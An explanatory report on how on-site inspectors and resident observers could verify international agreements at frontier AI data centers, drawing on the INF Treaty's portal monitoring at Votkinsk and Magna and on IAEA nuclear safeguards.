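# On-site inspectors and resident observers at frontier AI facilities

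## What would an inspector at an AI data center be there to check?

On-site inspection is a tool of arms control in which one state, or an international body, sends people into another state's facilities to judge whether that state is keeping an agreement. Governments have used it for missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear material. Several research groups now propose extending it to the data centers and laboratories where companies build the most capable AI models, so that rival states, above all the United States and China, could check each other's activities there. No treaty yet provides for this. The host is the state or company that opens its site, and the inspecting side is the state or international body that sends the inspectors.

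The idea became more politically realistic in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two months later, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. A government that agreed to slow down would want to know whether its rival was slowing down too.

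### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three ingredients that developers use to build them: data (the text and other material a model learns from), algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic). A large developer connects tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in a data center, a warehouse-like building with heavy-duty power and cooling.

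Training starts with a model whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are more or less random. Software runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After trillions of words, the model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and scored tasks to shape its skills and behavior, a stage called post-training. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. It uses the same kind of chips as training, and recent "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made it a larger share of total computing.

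Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. That is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40% of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations each. The cluster in this example would finish a run of that size in three days.

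Compute is the easiest of the three ingredients for an inspector to check. Anyone can copy data or code in moments, and a host could hardly prove that it had kept no copy. Chips are physical objects, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, bases its case for compute on that fact. Frontier training needs huge numbers of chips, large clusters of them are hard to hide, and a government can count them or withhold them. Few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and Harack and colleagues add that a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the leading designs.

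An inspector cannot tell a chip's workload, the computation it is carrying out, by looking at it. The same rack can be used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and to train a new model overnight, and it looks the same from the aisle. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state watching from outside, by satellite or through its intelligence services, can learn the rough scale of a data center and perhaps what hardware it holds. The state needs the host's cooperation to learn reliably whether the computing there complies with a rule.

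### Why a rival would want to look

A government that cannot see into a rival's AI project has to guess what is happening there, and its guess may be frightening. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state could resort to sabotage because it fears that the rival will gain a strategic advantage or build a system nobody can control.

The best-known account of where this leads is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that states will threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The means of sabotage range from espionage and covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattacks and physical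 attacks on data centers.

Inspection matters here because sabotage on bad information is dangerous for everyone. A data center that only serves a chatbot can look, from orbit, much like one that is training a threatening new model, and a nervous state might strike both. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to act. (They would rather have AI systems than people do the looking, since people notice and leak things.)

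This seems right but incomplete, because inspections reassure a rival only if what the inspectors see is reassuring. An inspector who found a real bid for dominance would give the other side a case for attacking. Some states might also refuse inspections. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a state which expects its lead to become lasting and decisive has little reason to warn its rival. The bargain makes most sense when both sides expect to go on developing AI and neither thinks a small lead will become permanent.

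### Four promises

Nobody can inspect for "responsible development". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, whose authors include both Americans and Chinese, take up the question of how goals of that sort can become concrete claims that someone can check. Four such claims, or promises, cover most of what an observer at an AI site might have to check. They run roughly from easiest to hardest:

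1. The chip count: the declared chips are where they should be.
2. The training limit: no training run above a set size goes undeclared.
3. The research ban: certain research, such as AI systems developing their successors unaided, is not going on.
4. The safety tests: the developer has carried out the tests it agreed to.

To check the chip count, an inspector walks the halls and compares the chips in the racks with the host's declaration. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on enforcing American export controls, lists this as an established but invasive method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification techniques, also rates physical inspection as deployable now. The main obstacle is political, because armed forces that regard their chips as part of their military power will not want a rival to know where all of them are.

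In Daley's worked example of the training limit, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any run above a set number of operations, and to let it go ahead only under monitoring. Inspectors can use the chip count to work out the most a site could have computed, but not how the host used that capacity. Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden run.

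A host could also cheat by splitting one large run into a thousand small jobs, each below the limit. Harack and colleagues answer that inspectors could test a random sample of the small jobs. If inspectors test 1% of all jobs, the chance of missing every one of a thousand illicit pieces is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that inspectors can recognize an illicit piece when they test it, which may be the harder part. As algorithms improve, developers also get more capability from the same number of operations, so a limit that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next.

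The research ban covers what people and machines are working on, regardless of how much computation they use. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. This prospect worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, would therefore restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training.

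Researchers already use AI heavily, and whether their research counts as assisted or autonomous depends on who is directing the work. An inspector can't see that in the machine hall and would have to read code and documents and question staff, methods that Wasil and colleagues list for visits to developers. Interviews are useful when the stakes are low, but Harack and colleagues note that when the stakes are high, a host can keep witnesses away from the interviewer or staff the forbidden project with loyal people from the start.

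Safety tests come last because they are hard to check fully, although confirming that a developer followed a testing procedure is easier than checking the research ban. A test leaves records and possibly witnesses, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts compliance with safety-testing protocols among the things that outsiders could check today or soon. A rival would also want to know that the model tested was the model in use, and that passing was good evidence of safety. Even the developer may be unsure about the second point. The Board notes that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models are not good enough to verify them reliably to other parties. Checking these further points also brings the inspector close to the weights, which the host has most reason to guard.

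### Proving that something is absent

The training limit and the research ban are harder to check than the size of the task suggests, because they are promises that something is not happening. Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as a nuclear test proves possession of a bomb, but no single demonstration can prove that it lacks one. Even if a host opens a laboratory, introduces the team and accounts for all its work, the inspecting side will still wonder whether another team exists elsewhere.

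Inspectorates cannot remove this problem, so they try to reduce it. They start from declarations, which replace a general denial with specific statements that an inspector could show to be false. States also search for anything the declarations omit. If the forbidden activity needs an input in limited supply, inspectors can track how that input is used. For example, if a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for the work of 950,000, any hidden activity has to run on the other 50,000. This method works much better for chips than for researchers or ideas, which is a large part of the reason the research ban is harder to check than the training limit. It also depends on the total of a million being correct, and secret chip production or an undeclared site would make that total wrong. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats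 the possibility of undeclared sites as a critical challenge for agreements of this kind.

Verification always leaves some doubt, and how much to accept is a political choice. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept rather than a seismologist's calculation. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the only category that would have required intrusive inspection.

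### Visitors and residents

A visiting inspector comes for a limited time, on schedule or at short notice. A resident observer stays at a site for months or years and watches it continuously, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants under the INF Treaty of 1987. Visits work fairly well for checking the chip count, because an operator could not move 100,000 installed chips in an afternoon. They work less well for checking the training limit, because a cluster that can repeat a frontier run of 2024 in three days could do so between two monthly visits. Unless the chips kept logs, the next inspector would find no sign of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that periodic inspections take a great deal of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident observers could monitor a site continuously, but this would take even more labor, and they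 would still need records from the machines to know what the chips were computing.

Who sends the inspectors affects both how easily they are admitted and how far a rival believes them. Domestic inspectors answer to the host's own government, so they are easier to admit, but a rival has little reason to believe them. A rival would find inspectors it sends itself more credible, but the host would be more reluctant to let them in. International inspectors, who work for a joint body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fall somewhere between. Daley's worked case relies on a joint body of this kind, a secretariat that would receive records of chip use and request managed access when the evidence pointed to a violation. Managed access is entry under rules that let the host cover or withhold anything the check does not need.

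AI companies have begun to admit another kind of long-term outsider. Nolan (2026) reported one such arrangement in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Those evaluators were invited by the company rather than chosen by a rival government.

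## How did resident inspectors work under the INF Treaty?

For almost thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in the Urals while Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors watched one in Utah. This is the closest precedent for a resident observer sent by a rival government. The inspections were part of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, about 2,700 missiles. A month later Reagan created the On-Site Inspection Agency, a branch of the Defense Department, to send out American inspectors and escort Soviet ones. Joseph Harahan points out in the agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, that neither country had opened its arms factories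 to round-the-clock inspection before, so managers, inspectors and escorts had to learn the work as they went.

### Two plants

Most INF inspections were visits by teams of up to ten people, who normally had 24 hours at a site. But at one plant in each country, the other side could station up to 30 inspectors for as long as 13 years. Under this arrangement, known as portal monitoring, they could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter day and night but could not enter the plant.

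Harahan's chapter *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how the two governments chose the plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. Its factory had assembled three of the missile types that the treaty banned, including the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20s were leaving among the SS-25s.

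The United States had no plant in the same position. Under the treaty, if a country assembled nothing that resembled a banned missile, the other side could monitor an agreed plant that had once produced banned missiles. The two sides agreed on Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987. That production line had been shut for a year when the Soviet inspectors arrived in July 1988, so they had much less to discover than the Americans did. The United States accepted them largely in exchange for access to Votkinsk. If, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a missile that looked like a banned one, both sides would lose the right to monitor each other's plants.

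### Finding a difference of 20 centimeters

The SS-20 and the SS-25 had similar first stages and traveled in canisters of similar size and weight, inside similar railcars. Inspectors had to tell them apart through the walls of the canister and railcar by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25.

The two governments designed a series of screening steps, starting with limits on the exits. Under the treaty's Protocol on Inspections, large items could leave a monitored plant only through a single portal. The plant could have at most two other exits, with sensors on them, and aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency. At Votkinsk, the only ways out were one railway line and one road, both through the portal.

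Inspectors next checked the length of each departing vehicle, following detailed rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989. Infrared beams measured each vehicle as it passed at no more than ten kilometers an hour. Railcars could leave if they were shorter than 14 meters, and trucks could leave if their cargo sections were. For anything longer, the Soviets had to give 30 minutes' notice and declare whether it carried a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. If they declared no missile, the inspectors looked inside to check. If they declared one, the inspectors climbed into the railcar, measured the canister and sent the car through an X-ray machine called CargoScan.

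CargoScan drew the railcar past a narrow beam at about 18 centimeters per second. Each pixel of the image covered 7.2 millimeters, so the difference between the two second stages would span roughly 28 pixels. The rules limited the image to the cylindrical part of the second stage, with margins of 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other, because the Soviets did not want the Americans to see the rest of the missile. The Soviets could cover everything else with shielding, and they attached radiation detectors to the outside of the car. If the readings showed that the beam had gone outside the agreed zone, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, and then scan again.

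As a last check, the inspectors could choose a missile eight times a year, have the front of its canister opened, and look in and measure the second stage without removing the missile. How useful this was depended on how many canisters left the plant. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 left in a year. If one of them held an SS-20, eight random openings would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten of them did, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three. A government trying to rebuild a useful force of SS-20s would therefore run a serious risk of being caught, but one smuggling out a single missile would probably succeed. CargoScan could cover every declared missile, which is why it mattered so much to Washington.

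In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* noted that it was unclear why the Soviets would hide a less capable missile inside the shell of a more capable one. This is a fair objection, and it means that finding no violations at the gate is weak evidence that the inspections deterred any. But the treaty's total ban made the inspectors' job easier in one respect. After the mid-1991 deadline for destroying the missiles, a single SS-20 would be a violation, so inspectors never had to count how many the Soviets had.

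### Thirty people at a gate

The first American team reached Votkinsk on July 2, 1988. The team began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter on its first day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of Harahan's chapter. A duty officer and three inspectors watched the portal on each shift, and American policy required everyone to work in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters were present for every measurement. At the end of each month, the team compiled its measurements in a report with two originals, one for each government.

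Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in 1991, described life at the site in an account that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. All the inspectors, whatever their specialty, worked several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. Thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, the Soviets often refused, and anyone who left had an escort. The protocol allowed trips of up to 50 kilometers from the site, for leisure only.

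Keeping four people on watch in 12-hour shifts takes 56 shifts a week, or nearly two for each member of a team of 30. The same people also did all the other work at the post. Most of them worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services Company, which won a $1.8 million contract in June 1988 and supplied up to 23 of the 30. The contractor's staff included civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. A few military officers and treaty specialists led the team and dealt with the Soviets.

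The Soviet team at Magna had a busier gate and simpler tools than the Americans at Votkinsk. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, and the inspectors checked all those leaving. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and made random patrols of the two-mile fence, usually on foot. They were looking for cargo at least 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The 1989 memorandum lowered the minimum length to 3.25 meters. The Americans had 28 television cameras and a computer to judge the size of vehicles, while the Soviets had four cameras and a pole painted with black and white stripes. American officials admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that their side's technology was sometimes "overkill."

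The Soviets also had the right to an X-ray machine at Magna but chose not to install one. Under the memorandum, they could instead directly view and measure every rocket stage above the size limit. Either side could end this arrangement by giving notice. Direct inspection gave the Soviets a better view of each item than an X-ray would have, and it worked because the Americans were willing to show the outside of their motors. The Americans needed an X-ray machine because the Soviets were more guarded about the SS-25.

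### A private company as host

Hercules was a private corporation, and its plant at Magna was still making rocket motors for other purposes. Harahan calls it the only American defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. To help the company, the government sent Navy Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski to Magna with a small staff of technical managers, contract specialists and security people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they worked with Hercules to put a nine-foot double fence around the 185-acre production area, and the government built a new road so that all large cargo leaving the plant would pass the Soviet post. Every employee, including the senior managers, received training on the treaty and on security precautions.

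The preparations took about seven months, and Congress and the press followed them closely. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who headed the On-Site Inspection Agency, praised the company for cooperating "after a difficult start," in Harahan's words. He told local reporters that American escorts would always accompany the Soviets, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more." The escorts were part of American security, and one of the agency's three deputy directors, selected by the head of the FBI, dealt only with counterintelligence.

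The rules made some allowance for the factory's work. For example, trucks carrying nitroglycerin did not have to stop at the gate. The Soviet inspectors could measure each type of truck once. After that, they received 30 minutes' notice, from which they had to identify the truck and let it through. Both sides accepted this small gap in the inspection because delaying the trucks could have been dangerous.

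The host could reject names on the other side's list before any inspector arrived. Inspectors had much of the legal protection that diplomats have, and the host could not enter their living quarters, but it could require the removal of an inspector who broke the rules. It could examine all their equipment and refuse anything that could do more than the treaty required. The radios that inspectors carried on patrol could work on only one agreed frequency.

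Hercules shows that an American company can host a rival country's inspectors without closing its plant. It is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because Hercules was a military contractor and the inspectors were checking for a product it no longer made. A frontier AI company would be letting inspectors into its main business, and it may also have stronger legal grounds to refuse them.

### Reciprocity

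Soviet officials at Votkinsk, in the Urals, frequently cited the treatment of Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, in arguments with the Americans. The two American colonels who took turns commanding the Votkinsk post often flew on to Utah during trips home to see the conditions for themselves. US officials repeatedly applied two principles to Soviet questions: keep to the treaty, and treat the inspectors at both sites alike.

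Each country built permanent housing for the other's inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans built a $1.6 million complex for the Soviets in West Jordan, Utah, with a swimming pool, a tennis court and a jogging path. Soviet engineers built three dormitories and an office building at Votkinsk. The two teams moved in about two weeks apart, in April 1989.

Harahan writes that reciprocity complicated these inspections more than any other kind under the treaty, because a side that made a concession at its own plant would claim the same one at the other. Reciprocity probably also kept both hosts reasonable, since a Soviet official who made things difficult for the American inspectors risked similar treatment for the 30 Soviet inspectors in Utah.

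### The CargoScan crisis

CargoScan was the most important piece of equipment at Votkinsk and the last to start working. It did not exist when the treaty was signed. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that it cost between $6 million and $14 million, and that Senator Jesse Helms, a critic of the treaty, thought it should have been in place by December 1988. It was still not in place at the end of the first treaty year. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the building for it, and then both sides had to agree on how to operate it.

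The Soviets asked for extensive test results because a powerful enough X-ray might reveal details of the rocket motor, including the composition of its fuel. American officials privately called these requests reasonable. But for nearly 21 months, the Americans could see inside a closed canister only by using one of their eight annual openings.

Disputes of this kind went to the Special Verification Commission, where American and Soviet delegates had been meeting in Geneva since June 1988. The commission had no judge and took no votes, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed. Problems at the two plants took up much of its first 18 months, and the memorandum of December 1989 was its most significant product, according to the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The memorandum's annexes specify equipment down to the model numbers of printers and traffic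 lights. They also favored the host by letting a missile leave unscanned if CargoScan broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, unless the Soviets or an outside event had caused the fault.

This level of detail did not prevent a crisis. Technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, and the Americans declared the system ready. In late February the Soviets raised concerns about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and radiation safety. On March 1 a railcar came out carrying a declared missile. The inspectors measured it and asked for a scan, but the Soviets refused. By agreement, the car sat under constant watch in a nearby inspection building while the two governments talked.

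Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, described the wait in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). He denied a newspaper claim that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. As he remembered it, the guards put their weapons on the floor and everyone tossed a football around. But the factory was under pressure because its customer, the Defense Ministry, charged fines for late delivery. The Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would like to contribute.

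On March 9 the Soviets announced that the car was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, and he used one of the year's permitted canister openings. Inspectors shone flashlights into the canister and saw three stages, which pointed to an SS-25. The car then left without a scan. Two more missile cars also left unscanned that day, after inspectors had examined them by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days reviewing the procedures and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine within the memorandum's rules. The machine was scanning missiles by the end of March.

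The inspectors could not hold a train, but they could photograph it, object and report to Washington. They could also open the canister, a check that did not depend on the disputed machine, and this limited the doubt in the dispute over the first car. Lifflander says that the Americans classed the affair as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which left both governments room to settle it. Both governments had good reason to settle, since they were negotiating a larger treaty on long-range missiles, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

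### The cost of one gate

The best cost figures come from an Air Force captain's master's thesis, *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (Trembley, 1990). It cites an official estimate of $12.4 million for the monitoring system at Votkinsk, excluding research, development and testing. Setting up, running and supplying the post cost more than $10 million in its first year or so. American and Soviet aircraft carried in over 400 tons of equipment and supplies. The Americans had to import almost everything they consumed because the Soviet economy could not reliably supply even ordinary food. The On-Site Inspection Agency's whole budget, for all its inspections and escorts, was about $50 million a year.

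These sums were small compared with the cost of the missiles, but they grow with the number of gates. A National Security Council official quoted by Trembley estimated that monitoring one pair of plants under START would cost $500 million over 15 years, or about $33 million a year. He also expected START and a parallel treaty on conventional forces to add $200 million to $500 million a year to the cost of American counterintelligence. He expected the inspection agency's own budget to grow by less, $200 million to $300 million, so guarding against the other side's inspectors could cost more than sending one's own.

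### What the gate never covered

Lajoie said in 1988 that inspection gave Washington more confidence about particular sites but was not "an anytime/anywhere regime." The residents watched one plant in each country. At Votkinsk they were looking for something the size of an SS-20, so a vehicle too short to hold one could pass whatever it carried. Satellites and visiting inspectors had to cover the rest. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that each side had alleged about half a dozen minor violations in the first year, most involving a stray training missile or launcher that satellites had spotted.

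Portal monitoring ended in May 2001, with the treaty's other inspections. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that the parties then had only national technical means, their own satellites and other remote sensors, to monitor a ban that had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile, which Washington later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and made its own accusations, including that American land-based missile-defense launchers could fire banned cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the Special Verification Commission met about these complaints in November 2016, without progress, and again in December 2017. The United States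 gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would probably not have settled the dispute even if they had still been there, because it was about how far the 9M729 could fly, and measuring a missile's dimensions does not show its range. The United States believed that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then put the same missile on trucks, which the treaty did not allow. Podvig and Woolf add that the treaty's procedures suited the missiles of the 1980s and offered no good way to check the characteristics of new ones, but they put more weight on politics. Both governments wanted the treaty to survive in 1990 and found a technical answer within weeks, but neither was in a position to defend it by 2018.

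### A gate and a cable

Votkinsk suited portal monitoring unusually well. The banned missile was longer than a bus and had to leave by rail or road through an exit that both sides had agreed on. It also differed in length from the permitted missile, and inspectors could measure that difference without learning how the missile worked.

A trained AI model has none of these properties. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. It could be copied out of the building in under three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. The original would remain in place, so an inspector who checked the next morning would find nothing missing. A data center that serves customers also needs its network connections open all day, and inspectors could search the traffic only by reading it, which few hosts would allow. A model also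 has no equivalent of the 20 centimeters, since a file's size does not show whether its owner trained it within the agreed limits.

Some of the INF inspection methods would suit AI facilities better than watching the gate would. CargoScan's restricted image is an early form of managed access, and a host could similarly limit inspectors to one agreed measurement of a computer system. Random testing of computing jobs would be the counterpart to random openings. Watching the gate makes more sense for chips, which arrive and leave by truck.

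Better monitoring of the cables would not remove another difference between missiles and AI models. An SS-20 was of no use to the Soviet army until it left the factory, but a developer can use a forbidden model to write code or design its successor in the same building where the model was trained, and only the results need to leave.

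## How do IAEA inspectors check nuclear plants, and where have they been stopped?

Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna, who had to stay outside the factory, inspectors from the IAEA, a United Nations-affiliated agency, go inside working nuclear plants because the same equipment can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that centrifuges making fuel for power stations can be rearranged to make uranium for bombs, and that reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. AI chips raise a similar problem because they too can be used for permitted or forbidden purposes.

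Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material.

### Auditing uranium

Safeguards work like a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear facilities, and the operators keep accounts of the material in each. The opening stock, plus deliveries, minus shipments, gives the amount that should be there. Inspectors compare this with what they find and call the difference "material unaccounted for." The difference is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes, so inspectors must judge whether it is too large to have an innocent explanation.

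The audit depends on knowing the building, so a state must submit each plant's layout and the planned flow of material through it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency uses this information to decide where to measure. Inspectors then compare the plant with the plans during construction and afterward. They mostly look around and measure lengths, but they sometimes bring instruments that can detect an altered room or a hidden one below. States could originally wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived to send their plans, but the current rule requires preliminary plans as soon as the government decides to build.

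Inspectors count containers, tip them to feel their weight, take radiation readings and send samples to laboratories. They have to check for two kinds of theft, since a state could empty a few containers or take a little from many. If a store holds 400 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, a state could get 8 kilograms by emptying four. Inspectors would have to check about 175 cans at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, but a quick check would be enough to spot an empty can. The state could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. Inspectors would then need to test only about 11 cans for the same chance, but with instruments precise enough to detect that 5% was missing. Baker says that inspectors make rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a small random sample.

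Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating this work at every visit. After measuring a container, inspectors close it with a seal that shows tampering, or leave it in view of a camera. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. The agency also protects the cameras against tampering. As a concession to the hosts, some cameras don't send live pictures out of the plant. In 2021 inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, according to the IAEA's *Bulletin*.

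### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice. It calls this amount a "significant quantity," roughly enough that it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. Its glossary estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. These estimates guide the timeliness goal, the longest the agency should go without checking. For uranium, the figures depend on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and the IAEA classes uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched.

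| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

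The intervals are a compromise between early detection and cost. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly check could make bomb parts before the next one. The quantities are also disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That would lower the plutonium figure to about one kilogram, and inspectors would need more precise measurements to detect such a small loss.

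### Plants where inspectors are nearly always present

A plant where plutonium flows through the pipes all day needs more than monthly visits. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, was designed to extract about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, or 1,000 significant quantities. A measurement error of 1% of that flow could hide the loss of 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. The agency therefore planned to have inspectors there around the clock whenever the plant was running. They have instruments that track the liquid in the tanks, and an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with Japanese inspectors. They also checked the pipework during construction, since radiation would later make much of it unreachable.

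Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to give inspectors daily access on request to its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow for 15 years. It also agreed to accept electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and to raise the number of inspectors cleared to work in the country to between 130 and 150.

Few sites get this much attention. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 sites, a little over two per site. The *Bulletin* put the number of regular inspectors at about 275 around 2022, in a safeguards department of 870. Baker gives the verification budget for that year as about $150 million, or about $115,000 per site, compared with more than $10 million for the single American post at Votkinsk in its first year or so. The IAEA can spend so little per site because most sites hold material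 that is slow to turn into a weapon, and because seals and cameras monitor much of it between visits. Even so, IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists a rising workload and budget constraints among the department's challenges.

### What the host can refuse

The IAEA proposes each inspector by name, and the host state can refuse consent or withdraw it later. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its 35-country Board of Governors. A state can use its right to reject inspectors to keep out someone it suspects of spying, but also to remove the people who know its program best. In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran had the right to do this, and the IAEA could only protest.

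Hosts also get at least 24 hours' notice of most inspections, and their escorts may accompany the inspectors but not obstruct them. Governments have worried about industrial espionage from the beginning, and Baker notes that Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules. According to an official IAEA history from 1998, which Baker quotes, there had been no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970. That is reassuring about the period up to 1998, though a careful leak might have left no evidence.

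### Iraq and the buildings next door

Under the original system, inspectors checked the material a state had declared, at the sites it had declared, and had very limited means of looking elsewhere. Baker lists several explanations that experts have offered for this gap. Negotiators thought intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, and that most countries could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities on their own. They also saw wider access as politically unacceptable, and the agency had no good methods for finding hidden sites.

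Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons while under IAEA safeguards, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The outside world learned of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit UN inspectors with much wider powers. The IAEA's earlier accounts of Iraq's declared material had been of little use because they did not cover the weapons program.

The IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreements. A state that accepts the protocol must declare more, including every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. The agency can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already on the site. It can also ask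 to take samples almost anywhere in the country, although a state that cannot provide access may offer another way to answer the agency's questions.

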